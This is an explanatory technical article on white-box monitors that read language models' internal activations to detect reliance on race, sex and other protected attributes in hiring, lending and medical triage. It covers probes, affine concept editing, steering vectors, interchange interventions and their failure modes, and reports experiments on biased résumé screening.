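# White-box runtime monitors for reliance on protected attributes in hiring, lending and medical triage

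## What is being proposed, and what would it have to detect?

Employers, lenders and hospitals use AI models to screen, score and prioritise people. The law wholly or partly bars basing many of these decisions on traits such as race, sex, age or disability, which are called protected attributes. A white-box runtime monitor would read a model's internal calculations while the model handles a case, and flag the decision if it appeared to depend on a protected attribute.

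A company might use a large language model to screen job applicants. It would instruct the model to act as a screening agent, give it some text about the company and one résumé, and ask for a "Yes" or "No" on whether to interview the applicant. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested several commercial and open models this way, using résumés that differed only in a signal of race or gender, such as the name. A white-box runtime monitor would be a second program that reads the model's internal activations as it processes the résumé, estimates how much the applicant's apparent race or sex is affecting the answer, and holds the decision for a human reviewer if the estimate is too high.

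Reading the models' stated reasons failed to reveal reliance on race or gender in these experiments, though it would be a simpler method. Where interview rates differed significantly between groups, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had another model, GPT-4o, review it. They found no mention of race or gender.

### What the monitor reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The lists pass through dozens of layers, each of which recalculates them using the surrounding text. The model uses the last layer's output to compute how probable "Yes" and "No" are as the next word. Seeing any of this requires white-box access, which means access to the model's weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training) and activations as well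 as its inputs and outputs.

The numbers are unlabelled, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. To build a probe for sex, they run the model on many résumés from applicants whose sex they know, record the activations, and fit a simple formula (often a logistic regression) that tells the two groups apart. This can work because language models tend to represent a concept as a direction. A list of 5,000 numbers, for example, marks a point in a 5,000-dimensional space, and moving in one particular direction through that space shifts the representation from "male" towards "female". Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) review a large body of evidence for this pattern in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, but note that some features do not seem to follow it.

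Karvonen and Marks found their attribute directions by subtraction. At each layer they averaged the activations over texts signalling one group, did the same for the other group, and took the difference:

d = (mean activation, group 1) − (mean activation, group 2)

They then divided each entry of d by its usual spread and scaled the result to length one. Projecting a new applicant's activations onto this direction gives a single number showing how far the model's representation of that applicant lies towards one group or the other.

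A runtime monitor takes such a reading on every live decision. In an audit, an auditor assembles a set of applications before or after deployment, runs the model on them and reports how it behaved overall. The audit covers only the conditions the auditor thought to include. Karvonen and Marks found that models with almost no gap between groups in a simple test showed gaps of up to 12% in interview rates once the prompt included realistic details such as a company's name and a description of its culture.

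*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) presents runtime monitors that treat the decision-maker as a closed box and keep running statistics on its decisions. White-box monitors, which look inside the model, are less developed. Huang and colleagues sketch a "Causal Auditor" for hiring. A reviewer could use it to trace a phrase in the model's justification, such as "limited leadership potential", to passages in the résumé and to internal features, and then test whether swapping those features changes the assessment. They call the tool speculative, and the reviewer would use it to investigate a recommendation the model had already made. Karvonen and Marks ran code on the model's activations during each decision, but the code altered the activations to remove bias and did not raise alarms.

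### Four things that "the model is biased" can mean

The weakest claim is that the model encodes the attribute, meaning that someone can read it from the activations whether or not it affects the decision. Suppose a résumé carries the name Claire and mentions captaining a women's rowing team. A probe classifies the applicant as female with near certainty, and the model invites her to an interview, as it would have invited an otherwise identical Daniel. A language model can hardly avoid encoding sex, because it needs some representation of it to write "she" in a summary. Huang and colleagues warn that finding demographic information inside a hiring model does not show that the information affected the recommendation.

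The monitor has to detect whether the model relied on a protected attribute in a given decision. The model did so if, for example, it answers "No" to Claire's résumé and "Yes" to the same résumé under Daniel's name. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, changed its answer with the demographic signal. In that scenario the model favoured Black and female candidates. Reliance can therefore disadvantage either group, and a monitor should be designed without assuming which.

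A model can also rely on a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. This gap alone does not prove that the models were responding to race because, as Karvonen and Marks concede, a college also indicates prestige, region and academic focus. They found better evidence when they suppressed the race direction, which they had derived from a separate set of texts, and the gap shrank.

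That result shows the limit of what a monitor could detect about proxies. A monitor watching the race direction could detect the use of "Howard" as a proxy if the model turns the word into a representation of race and that representation then affects the answer. It would miss the proxy if the model has learned to give weight to certain colleges without representing race, even though the effect on applicants might be identical.

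The last meaning is a difference in outcomes, where the model recommends one group less often than another. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. It analyses about 4 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. The vendor's models scored applicants on how they played online games that contained no overt demographic information. The paper applies the US "four-fifths" rule of thumb, which flags a job if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Pooled over all jobs, the selection rates were 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When each job was tested separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants, after a correction for the number of tests.

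Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) illustrates how a tool can look even-handed on average while often recommending Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Finding such a pattern requires counts over many applicants, so a monitor that examines one decision at a time cannot find it. A gap in outcomes can also exist without any single decision relying on a protected attribute, for instance when groups differ in a qualification that the model weighs the same way for everyone. The law treats reliance and outcome gaps separately, in the US as disparate treatment and disparate impact.

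### Reliance as a comparison of two decisions

Reliance is a counterfactual notion: the decision would change if the attribute, or the model's representation of it, were different and all else stayed the same. Write f(x, a) for the model's decision on an applicant with attribute a, where x stands for everything else in the application, and let a′ be a different value of the attribute. The decision relies on the attribute if

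f(x, a) ≠ f(x, a′)

Most models compute a probability before they give an answer, so a finer measure is available. With p for the probability of "Yes",

Δ = p(x, a) − p(x, a′)

Suppose the company interviews anyone who scores above 0.50. One applicant scores 0.46 but would have scored 0.58 with a different value of the protected attribute, and so loses an interview. Another scores 0.81 instead of 0.93, the same shift of 0.12, and still gets one. The first formula flags only the first applicant, while the second gives both the same value. Whoever sets up a monitor has to choose between the two formulas. Where employers rank candidates instead of applying a cut-off, the shift itself may decide who gets an interview.

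Testing the effect of a protected attribute with all else the same requires deciding which related details to hold fixed. Changing the name on a résumé from James to Jane while keeping Morehouse, a men's college, measures dependence on the name alone, but it produces a very unlikely applicant. Changing the college too makes the applicant more plausible, but then any effect of the college, which is a proxy for sex, counts as an effect of sex. A monitor that works on activations avoids implausible résumés by changing the model's representation of the attribute instead of the text, but it requires showing that the representation is the right one.

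In live use, only one of the two decisions takes place. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) studies a close analogue outside discrimination. It compares language models' runs on questions with and without a hint to establish whether the model relied on the hint. The monitors, some reading text and others activations, had to detect that reliance from the hinted run alone. One baseline was a crude rule that assumed reliance whenever the model's answer matched the hint.

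A hiring monitor that flagged every rejection of a Black applicant would catch every case in which the applicant was rejected for being Black, but it would also flag every rejection on the merits. Two figures are therefore needed to describe a monitor's performance. The true-positive rate is the share flagged among decisions that relied on the protected attribute, and the false-positive rate is the share flagged among decisions that did not.

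A detector can score well because its test cases were too easy. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on activation monitors for AI agents, cites a score of 0.998, where 1 means perfect separation of the test cases, and cautions that such a score need not mean the detector identifies malicious content. Similarly, a probe for reliance could score well by learning to recognise women's résumés, without detecting whether the model relied on gender in its decision.

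### Which models make these decisions

Employers already use language models in recruitment, though estimates of how widely they use AI vary greatly. In a December 2025 survey of 1,908 HR professionals by the US Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), 39% said their organisation used AI in HR and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. Among the largest organisations, 60% used it in HR. Bommasani and colleagues cite a figure of over 90% for US employers that rely on hiring algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Part of the gap is probably due to differing definitions, since "hiring algorithms" can include much older and simpler software.

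For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who use generative AI. One asks ChatGPT for a percentage match between a résumé and a job description. Another said she can "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of candidates an AI agent has approved. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. In *Key findings*, the ICO describes tools that score CVs, written answers and interview transcripts. Only a few of the employers regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. Many were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement, according to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*.

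However, a recruiter who pastes a résumé into ChatGPT can't access the model's activations, so only the company running the model could operate a white-box monitor for this kind of tool.

Credit looks different. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report on workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks, and warn against generalising from this sample. For credit scoring, the banks mainly used models based on decision trees, which pass an applicant through many short sequences of yes/no questions and combine the results. According to the annex, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), none reported using generative AI for credit scoring, and the AI models mostly supported human decisions, although some small retail loans were automated. Supervisory slides published by GLC Europe associate traditional banks with logistic regression and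 scorecards, which add up points for features such as income, and list neural networks only among the methods of fintech lenders. Scorecards and tree models have no activations for a probe to read, so in lending the monitor can be used only where a neural network does the scoring. For the other models, an examiner can inspect a scorecard's points directly and test a tree model by changing its inputs.

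Medicine uses several kinds of model. In the United States, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2024, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. Its definition covers any statistical or machine-learning model that produces a risk score, such as for readmission, so it includes many models without activations. Image models are the other large group. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US regulator had authorised by the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of those authorised in the last three years of that period. They note that authorisation does not show whether a device has been adopted.

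Language models have reached hospitals too. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports a survey in which 31.5% of US acute care hospitals had generative AI in their health records in 2024, for uses of all kinds. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* explains that language models are attractive for emergency triage, the ranking of arriving patients by urgency, because they can read free-text notes, whereas older models need structured data. But the evidence on triage comes largely from trials on past or invented cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the records of 39,375 past patients, and *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) noted that most earlier studies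 had used simulated scenarios.

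## How can a monitor tell that a model uses an attribute and does not merely represent it?

An accurate probe shows that a model encodes an attribute, but early research on language models often treated it as evidence that the model relies on that attribute. To establish reliance, researchers change the activations and observe how the output changes. The same operations can produce a reliance score for a single decision.

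### Building a probe

To build a probe for sex, an employer might collect 2,000 labelled résumés, set 400 aside for testing and run its screening model on the other 1,600. The employer saves the model's activations at one layer, for instance at the last token, when the model has processed the whole résumé and is about to answer. This gives a list of numbers, h, and a label for each résumé.

The probe gives every number in the list a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and turns the total into a probability:

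P(female) = σ(w·h + c)

Here w·h is the weighted sum, c is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and c until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, while the screening model's own weights stay fixed. For example, if a layer has only three activations, (1.2, −0.5, 2.0), and the trained probe has weights (0.9, −0.4, 0.6) and a constant of −1.0, the total is 1.08 + 0.20 + 1.20 − 1.0 = 1.48, which gives a probability of 0.81.

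The employer then picks a threshold. The probe classifies this applicant as female at 0.5 but not at 0.9. The employer uses the 400 résumés set aside to measure how often the probe is right about applicants outside the training set. The first names on these résumés should not occur in the training set, because otherwise the probe could score well just by memorizing that Claire is a woman's name.

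This procedure never uses the model's "Yes" or "No" answer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, calls this disconnect a main limitation. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe's accuracy measures what information the activations contain but not whether the model's predictions use it.

### What accurate probes turned out to mean

Researchers began training probes on language-processing models around 2015, mostly to find out what the models had learned about grammar. If a probe could recover the tense of a sentence, many researchers took this as a sign that the model used tense.

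Some early doubts concerned the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. A probe can learn this "control task" only by memorising words. A linear probe, the kind described above, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one. The flexible probe's success reveals little about ELMo, since it could learn random labels almost as well. An employer could run the same check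 by assigning each first name to one of two groups at random and training the probe on those groups.

Selectivity is an imperfect check because it depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probe read from a model with random weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe. Even a highly selective probe shows only that the model encodes the attribute.

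Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from one model's activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was almost the same, 82.9%, when the training sentences varied in tense. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations the models started with. When the same type of model started from random word representations instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

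Hiring models adapted from general language models are in a similar position because they start with whatever those models have learned about men and women.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured use directly by deleting a property from BERT's representations and checking whether the model got worse at predicting words. To delete the property, they trained a linear classifier to detect it, removed the directions the classifier relied on, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier could beat always guessing the most common answer. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions, since any deletion may make the model worse.

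Across six linguistic properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deleting the property reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy. A probe identified a word's broad part of speech with 92.3% accuracy, and deleting that information cut word prediction from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletion cut it only to 89.7%. Another probe detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, but deleting that information left word prediction at 94.2%, slightly higher than before.

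The phrase result needs two qualifications. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so the result depended somewhat on whether the word was hidden. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer than the one they edited. A hiring monitor faces the same problem. If race has already lowered the model's estimate of a candidate's ability by layer 10, deleting information about race at layer 20 will not reveal that effect.

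Probes can provide some evidence of use. Belinkov cites a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. The probe had evidently found information that the model could use. Probes are best seen as a way to find candidate directions, which researchers then have to test.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) found the same gap between detection and use in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The study examined how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It used a newer tool, a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that separates a model's activations into many features. Some features responded when a particular name was the right answer, and the ten best each separated their test cases perfectly. But with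 fifteen such features switched off at once, the model was still correct on 98% of sentences. The features that responded most selectively also tended to affect the output least, though a correlation across ten features is weak evidence. When the sentences were reworded, the features still detected their names perfectly, but their average effect on the output fell by about half, a change that a monitor based only on detection would have missed.

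### Changing the activations and watching the decision

Karvonen and Marks used a gentler edit than deletion, known as affine concept editing. Having found a direction u for each attribute, they computed where each group's average falls along it and took the midpoint, b, as neutral:

b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩)

The vectors r₊ and r₋ are the two groups' average activations, and the angle brackets denote projection onto u. For an applicant with activations v, the edit is

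v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

This edit moves the applicant along u to the midpoint between the group averages and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. If the averages project to 3.4 and −1.4, the midpoint is 1.0, so an applicant at 3.0 moves back by 2.0.

Setting the projection to zero would be simpler, but zero has no special meaning on this scale. In the example, it lies closer to the second group's average, so zeroing would make every applicant look slightly more like a member of that group. In preliminary tests by Karvonen and Marks, zeroing also left Gemma-3, one of Google's open models, unable to give valid answers.

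Applying the edit at every layer and token to remove bias greatly narrowed the gaps in interview rates. To use the edit in a monitor, the employer would run the model twice on each applicant, once normally and once with the edit, and compare the answers. A difference would be evidence that the model's representation of the attribute affected that decision.

Neutralising has a blind spot, however. An applicant whose projection already sits at the midpoint does not move, however sensitive the model may be to the attribute. Steering fills this gap by pushing the activations to many points along the direction. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, built an audit on this idea. They take an application from which they have removed explicit mentions of the attribute, move its activations to a neutral point, and then add a multiple of the attribute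 direction:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

The term ρv̂ is the application's existing component along the direction, and λ runs from −1 (for example, the masculine end) to 1 (the feminine end) in steps of 0.2. They record the model's output at each step, fit a straight line, and use its slope to measure sensitivity. If the probability of a "bad credit" verdict fell steadily from 0.30 at λ = −1 to 0.20 at λ = 1, the slope would be −0.05.

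In the limit of very small pushes, this slope is a directional derivative:

S = ∇f(h)·v

The gradient, ∇f(h), lists how fast the output changes as each activation changes, and its dot product with v gives the slope along the attribute direction. The slope is zero if the output does not respond to movement in that direction. Cyberey and colleagues average the slope over many test applications and check whether the average falls below a chosen tolerance, so their method is an audit. But the slope can also be computed for each application separately, and a runtime monitor could use it.

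Both methods start with a direction that separates two groups, then test whether it affects the decision. Distributed alignment search instead looks for the part of the activations that changes the decision. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, and *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) applied it to race in simulated university admissions and hiring.

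Their basic operation is an interchange intervention. Take two applicants, Lakesha and Connor, with different grades. The researchers run the model on both, cut the race component out of Lakesha's activations and put Connor's in its place:

H(t)′ = P⊥H(t) + P·H(s)

H(t) holds the activations for the target, Lakesha, and H(s) holds those for the source, Connor. P keeps only the part of the activations inside a "race subspace", which is spanned by a set of directions, and P⊥ keeps the rest. If the subspace is right, the model should now answer as it would for an application with Lakesha's grades and Connor's name. The researchers can check this by giving the model that application.

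The search starts from a guess at the subspace and adjusts it so that the two answers agree as often as possible over many pairs. Nguyen and Tan then measured agreement on new pairs, which reached 85% at the best location in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. The original method required researchers to find the right number of dimensions for the subspace by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made finding that number part of the training. Gemma 2B represents each token with 2,048 numbers, and Nguyen and Tan got the best results when removing bias with a subspace of 500 dimensions.

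Because the search learns from changes in the model's decisions, it gives more direct evidence of reliance than a probe trained on group labels. But the changes come from swapping names, and a name can signal age, class or religion as well as race. The method's first paper also describes a seemingly perfect representation of whether one word's meaning entails another's. Closer inspection showed that it could be broken down into representations of the individual words' identities. Similarly, a "race subspace" learned from names might partly encode the names themselves.

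### A reliance score for one decision

These methods can be combined into a number for a single applicant. Let m be the model's margin, meaning its internal score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", so that it answers "Yes" when m is above zero. Let p be the applicant's projection onto the attribute direction, b the neutral point, and g the slope of the margin along that direction, measured at this applicant's activations. Neutralising moves the activations back by p − b. If the margin changes at the steady rate g along the way, then

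margin after neutralising ≈ m − g(p − b)

and the attribute's contribution to the decision is

reliance score = g(p − b)

The formula is an illustration. Its neutral point comes from affine concept editing and its slope from the steering audit. Neither Karvonen and Marks nor Cyberey and colleagues proposed the score or tested it as a monitor.

A model might invite two applicants to an interview whose activations both project to 3.0 on the attribute direction. A probe that measures this projection gives the same value for both.

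| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, p | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Neutral point, b | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Slope, g | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Reliance score, g(p − b) | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Margin for "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin after neutralising | −0.3 | 0.46 |
| Answer after neutralising | No | Yes |

For applicant A, the attribute contributed more than the whole margin, so without it the model's output would have been "No". For applicant B, it made almost no difference. If the margin is the log-odds of "Yes", removing the attribute's contribution lowers the probability of an interview from 62% to 43% for A and from 62% to 61% for B. A plain probe would flag both applicants or neither.

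The slopes can differ because the later layers combine the attribute with other information in the activations, such as the job, the instructions and the applicant's record. This may be why Karvonen and Marks saw gaps appear when they added a company description to the prompt. The description could have changed how strongly race affected the answer without changing how the model represented race, although they did not measure slopes.

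The sign of the score shows whether the attribute helped or hurt the applicant. It helped applicant A, but someone rejected with a margin of −0.3 and a score of −0.8 would have been accepted at the neutral point (−0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5). Neutralising is a milder test than swapping groups. Moving an applicant from 3.0 to −1.0, the mirror-image position on the other side of the midpoint, doubles the distance and therefore the estimated effect. An applicant with a margin of 0.5 and a score of 0.3 keeps the interview after neutralising (0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2) but loses it after a swap (0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1). A monitor's designer has to choose which test to use, and the swap is closer to the everyday question of whether a man with the same record would have got the interview.

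### How the score can go wrong

The formula assumes that the margin changes at a steady rate between the applicant's position and the neutral point, which is often untrue of neural networks. Suppose the margin rises by 0.8 as the projection goes from 1.0 to 2.0 and then levels off. For an applicant at 3.0, the slope and therefore the score are almost zero, even though the attribute contributed 0.8. Fitting one line across many steering positions can also fail. If the probability of a bad verdict is 0.30 at both ends of the scale and 0.20 in the middle, the fitted slope is zero although the model responds to the attribute. Looking at more points, or neutralising the activations and running the rest of the model, addresses both problems. The slope is still useful for screening several attributes at once, because one gradient calculation gives the slope along every monitored direction.

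A more serious problem is that the score understates reliance when the attribute is spread over several directions. Say race affects the margin through two perpendicular directions that contribute 0.3 and 0.5. A monitor watching only the first reports 0.3, which is too little to overturn a margin of 0.6, although the total of 0.8 would overturn it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states the problem in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Attributes are probably often spread out in this way. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 36 directions before classifiers could no longer find phrase starts, a property with only two values, and Nguyen and Tan's race subspaces had hundreds of dimensions. A model may also have spare routes to the same answer, as Munigety's fifteen dispensable features suggest, so that removing any one route has little effect even if the model relies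 on the information.

The natural correction is to add up the contributions over a set of perpendicular directions:

reliance score = g₁(p₁ − b₁) + g₂(p₂ − b₂) + …

The monitor's builder can check whether the set of directions is large enough by neutralising all of it and training a fresh probe on the edited activations. If the fresh probe still recovers the attribute, the set has missed part of the representation. The fresh probe needs its own control, such as a probe trained on shuffled labels. *Refit the Probe* used this control on artificial tasks. The shuffled-label probes stayed at chance, between 49.8% and 50.2% on one task with two possible answers, while the real probes were almost perfect. But a larger set of directions is also more likely to include something other than the attribute.

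That leads to the opposite error, in which the score overstates reliance because the attribute direction overlaps with a legitimate qualification. Imagine that the women in the probe's training set had, on average, fewer years of experience than the men. The direction separating the groups would then point partly towards sex and partly towards experience:

u = 0.8a + 0.6q

with a for the pure sex direction and q for experience, at right angles to each other. Suppose the model ignores sex completely but gives experience a slope of 0.5. The slope along u is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. An applicant at 3.0 gets a score of 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6, enough to overturn a margin of 0.5, and the monitor raises a false alarm. Running the neutralised model would not expose the mistake, because the edit really does remove some of the applicant's experience and the answer really does flip.

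*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows mathematically that a trained probe can pick up features that belong to the model's main task. Elazar and colleagues encountered this problem when they deleted grammatical relations from BERT's activations. They then supplied the correct relations as extra input and retrained the output layer, but word prediction accuracy recovered from 7% to only 74%, compared with 94% before the deletion. They concluded that the deletion had also removed unrelated information.

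Better training data can prevent much of this. If the texts used to find the direction come in pairs that differ only in the name or pronoun, experience is the same in both groups and cancels out in the subtraction. Any remaining overlap comes from the model itself and might not be an error. A monitor should catch a model that represents a woman as less experienced than a man with the same résumé, because that model is treating sex as evidence about experience.

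Cyberey and colleagues checked for overlap by testing whether steering altered the influence of other variables. In a simulated credit task, they estimated how much of the variation in the model's verdicts each variable explained on its own (the first-order Sobol' index), first with no gender information and then under steering. The shares of the five most influential variables, which included credit history and length of employment, changed by no more than 0.01 under steering, compared with up to 0.07 when gendered names were added to the text. This is good evidence that their gender direction had little overlap with other variables in that task. However, the index assumes that the variables are independent, and they note that a few in their dataset were not. The index is also an average across applicants, so steering could still alter the influence of other variables for some of them.

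Finally, an edit can push activations into a state that the model never produces by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why with a geometric example. Suppose the activations of real applicants all lie within a circle of radius r, with one applicant at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). An edit that combines the first applicant's first coordinate with the second applicant's second coordinate gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and so outside the circle. The researchers also tested edits based on average differences, sparse autoencoders and alignment search in real models, and all of them moved activations away from their normal distribution.

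Unnatural activations caused by an intervention are harmless if later layers ignore them. Grant and colleagues call them "pernicious" when they switch on pathways that are normally dormant, since these can produce exactly the behaviour the researcher expected to see. A hiring decision might therefore flip after the attribute is neutralised, even though the model had never used the attribute on real applicants. In Nguyen and Tan's hiring experiment, deleting the race subspace from Gemma 2B caused a cruder failure. The model rejected everyone, so their measure of racial bias fell to zero. Deleting 500 random dimensions had the same effect. Replacing each applicant's race component with the average over all races worked much better, probably because it left the activations closer to normal.

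A full edit can push a model's activations outside their normal range. Grant and colleagues reduced this problem with an extra training term that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. The local slope largely avoids it because it measures the effect of a tiny change to the applicant's real activations, but for the same reason it misses curvature, which a full edit captures. A monitor could compute both measurements and treat a large disagreement as a reason not to trust either.

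The monitor should also compare the result with random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did. If moving applicant A by the same distance in a hundred random directions typically changes the margin by 0.05, a change of 0.8 along the attribute direction is unusually large. If random movements typically change it by 0.7, the model is sensitive to most movements at that point, and the flipped decision is weak evidence that it relied on the attribute.

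## What has been found inside language models that screen job applicants?

The most complete evidence comes from Karvonen and Marks. They changed the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from the IT sector to signal that the applicant was a Black or White man or woman.

### Gaps that appear once the prompt is realistic

Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discriminating by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal. Another, taken from earlier research, threatened legal consequences and prohibited both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups. The third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions. The longest set out principles of fair hiring and warned that a language model might favour one group even with good intentions.

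The instructions seemed to work with a simple prompt, and the four open models treated Black and White candidates almost alike. Karvonen and Marks then added Meta's name, the job's locations and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The racial gap in interview rates rose from 1.9 to 11.6 percentage points for the open model Mistral Small 24B. Race gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wherever the added details produced a clear gap, it favoured Black or female candidates, and the gender gaps were generally smaller than the race gaps.

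None of the four instructions was reliably the best. Mistral's race gap was 4.1 points under the explicit ban on favouring either side, compared with 13 to 15 points under the other three instructions. Gemini's gap under the same ban was 10.8 points, twice its gap under the instruction to check for hidden assumptions.

Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning shrank the race gaps. Karvonen and Marks describe the gaps as no longer measurable, although in their raw results GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by 2.7 to 5.4 percentage points. The gaps grew again when the prompt also said that more than 200 people had applied for only 10 interviews and told the model to accept roughly the top 10%. When few candidates get through, a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference. Under one instruction, GPT-4o invited 12.6% of Black candidates to interview,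 twice the 6.3% rate for White candidates.

The gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks removed an obvious possible cause, the language about diversity, from the text of Meta's careers page. The gaps also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

### Editing race and gender out of the activations

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models, because the companies behind the others do not give outsiders access to activations. They took the race and gender directions from a separate dataset of paragraph-long scenarios, written by a language model, about decisions such as hiring and credit. At every layer, they then moved each applicant's activations along those directions to the midpoint between groups. If the directions had captured only a quirk of the synthetic scenarios, the edit should have had little effect on how the models judged real résumés.

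The table gives averages over the four instructions, in percentage points. A plus sign means the model favoured Black candidates, and a minus sign means it favoured White candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Race gap, simple prompt | Race gap, Meta details added | Race gap after editing | Overall interview rate with Meta details, before → after editing | Change in MMLU score |
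|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7% → 32.9% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.5 | +2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 | 83.1% → 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +0.2 | 53.5% → 67.0% | −3.7 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps across all their tests are typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. These figures are averages, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. When instructed to check for hidden assumptions, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

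The overall interview rates deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in these rates mainly to the correction of bias, which fits Mistral well. Under the short legal reminder, editing lowered Mistral's interview rate for Black candidates from 44.1% to 27.0% and left the rate for White candidates at about 30%. Under the same reminder, editing Gemma-3 12B nearly closed the gap between the groups, but it also raised both rates sharply, from 43.2% to 71.6% for White candidates and from 55.9% to 73.0% for Black candidates.

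This leniency may be tolerable when the aim is to remove bias, but it would be a serious fault in a monitor that compares a model's answers before and after the edit. At least 17% of the Black candidates would switch from "No" to "Yes", so the monitor would report that they had been denied an interview because of their race, when the model had been favouring Black candidates. Comparing the edit with edits along random directions would help to show how much of the leniency comes from editing itself.

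### Race inferred from a college

When only a college's alumni network signalled race, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse by an average of 7.6 points. After editing, Mistral favoured candidates linked to Georgetown and Emory by 1.0 points, and Gemma-3 12B favoured them by 2.1 points.

This is some of the best evidence that a model can rely on an attribute it has inferred. The edit changes only the activations' position along the race and gender directions, which came from texts that signalled race through names or stated it outright. Neutralising race removed Mistral's preference for Howard, which suggests that the model had inferred race from the college and used it in the decision. A preference based on Howard's computing courses should have remained after the edit.

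The change could have other explanations. Karvonen and Marks matched the colleges by city and chose ones of broadly similar standing, but if the race direction overlaps with prestige, the edit would also remove some information about prestige. Their formula neutralises gender as well as race, and Morehouse is a men's college, so gender might account for a little of the change. A useful control would be to run the same edit on résumés from two predominantly White colleges of unequal prestige. If the model's preference between them remained after the edit, the race direction would look more specific to race.

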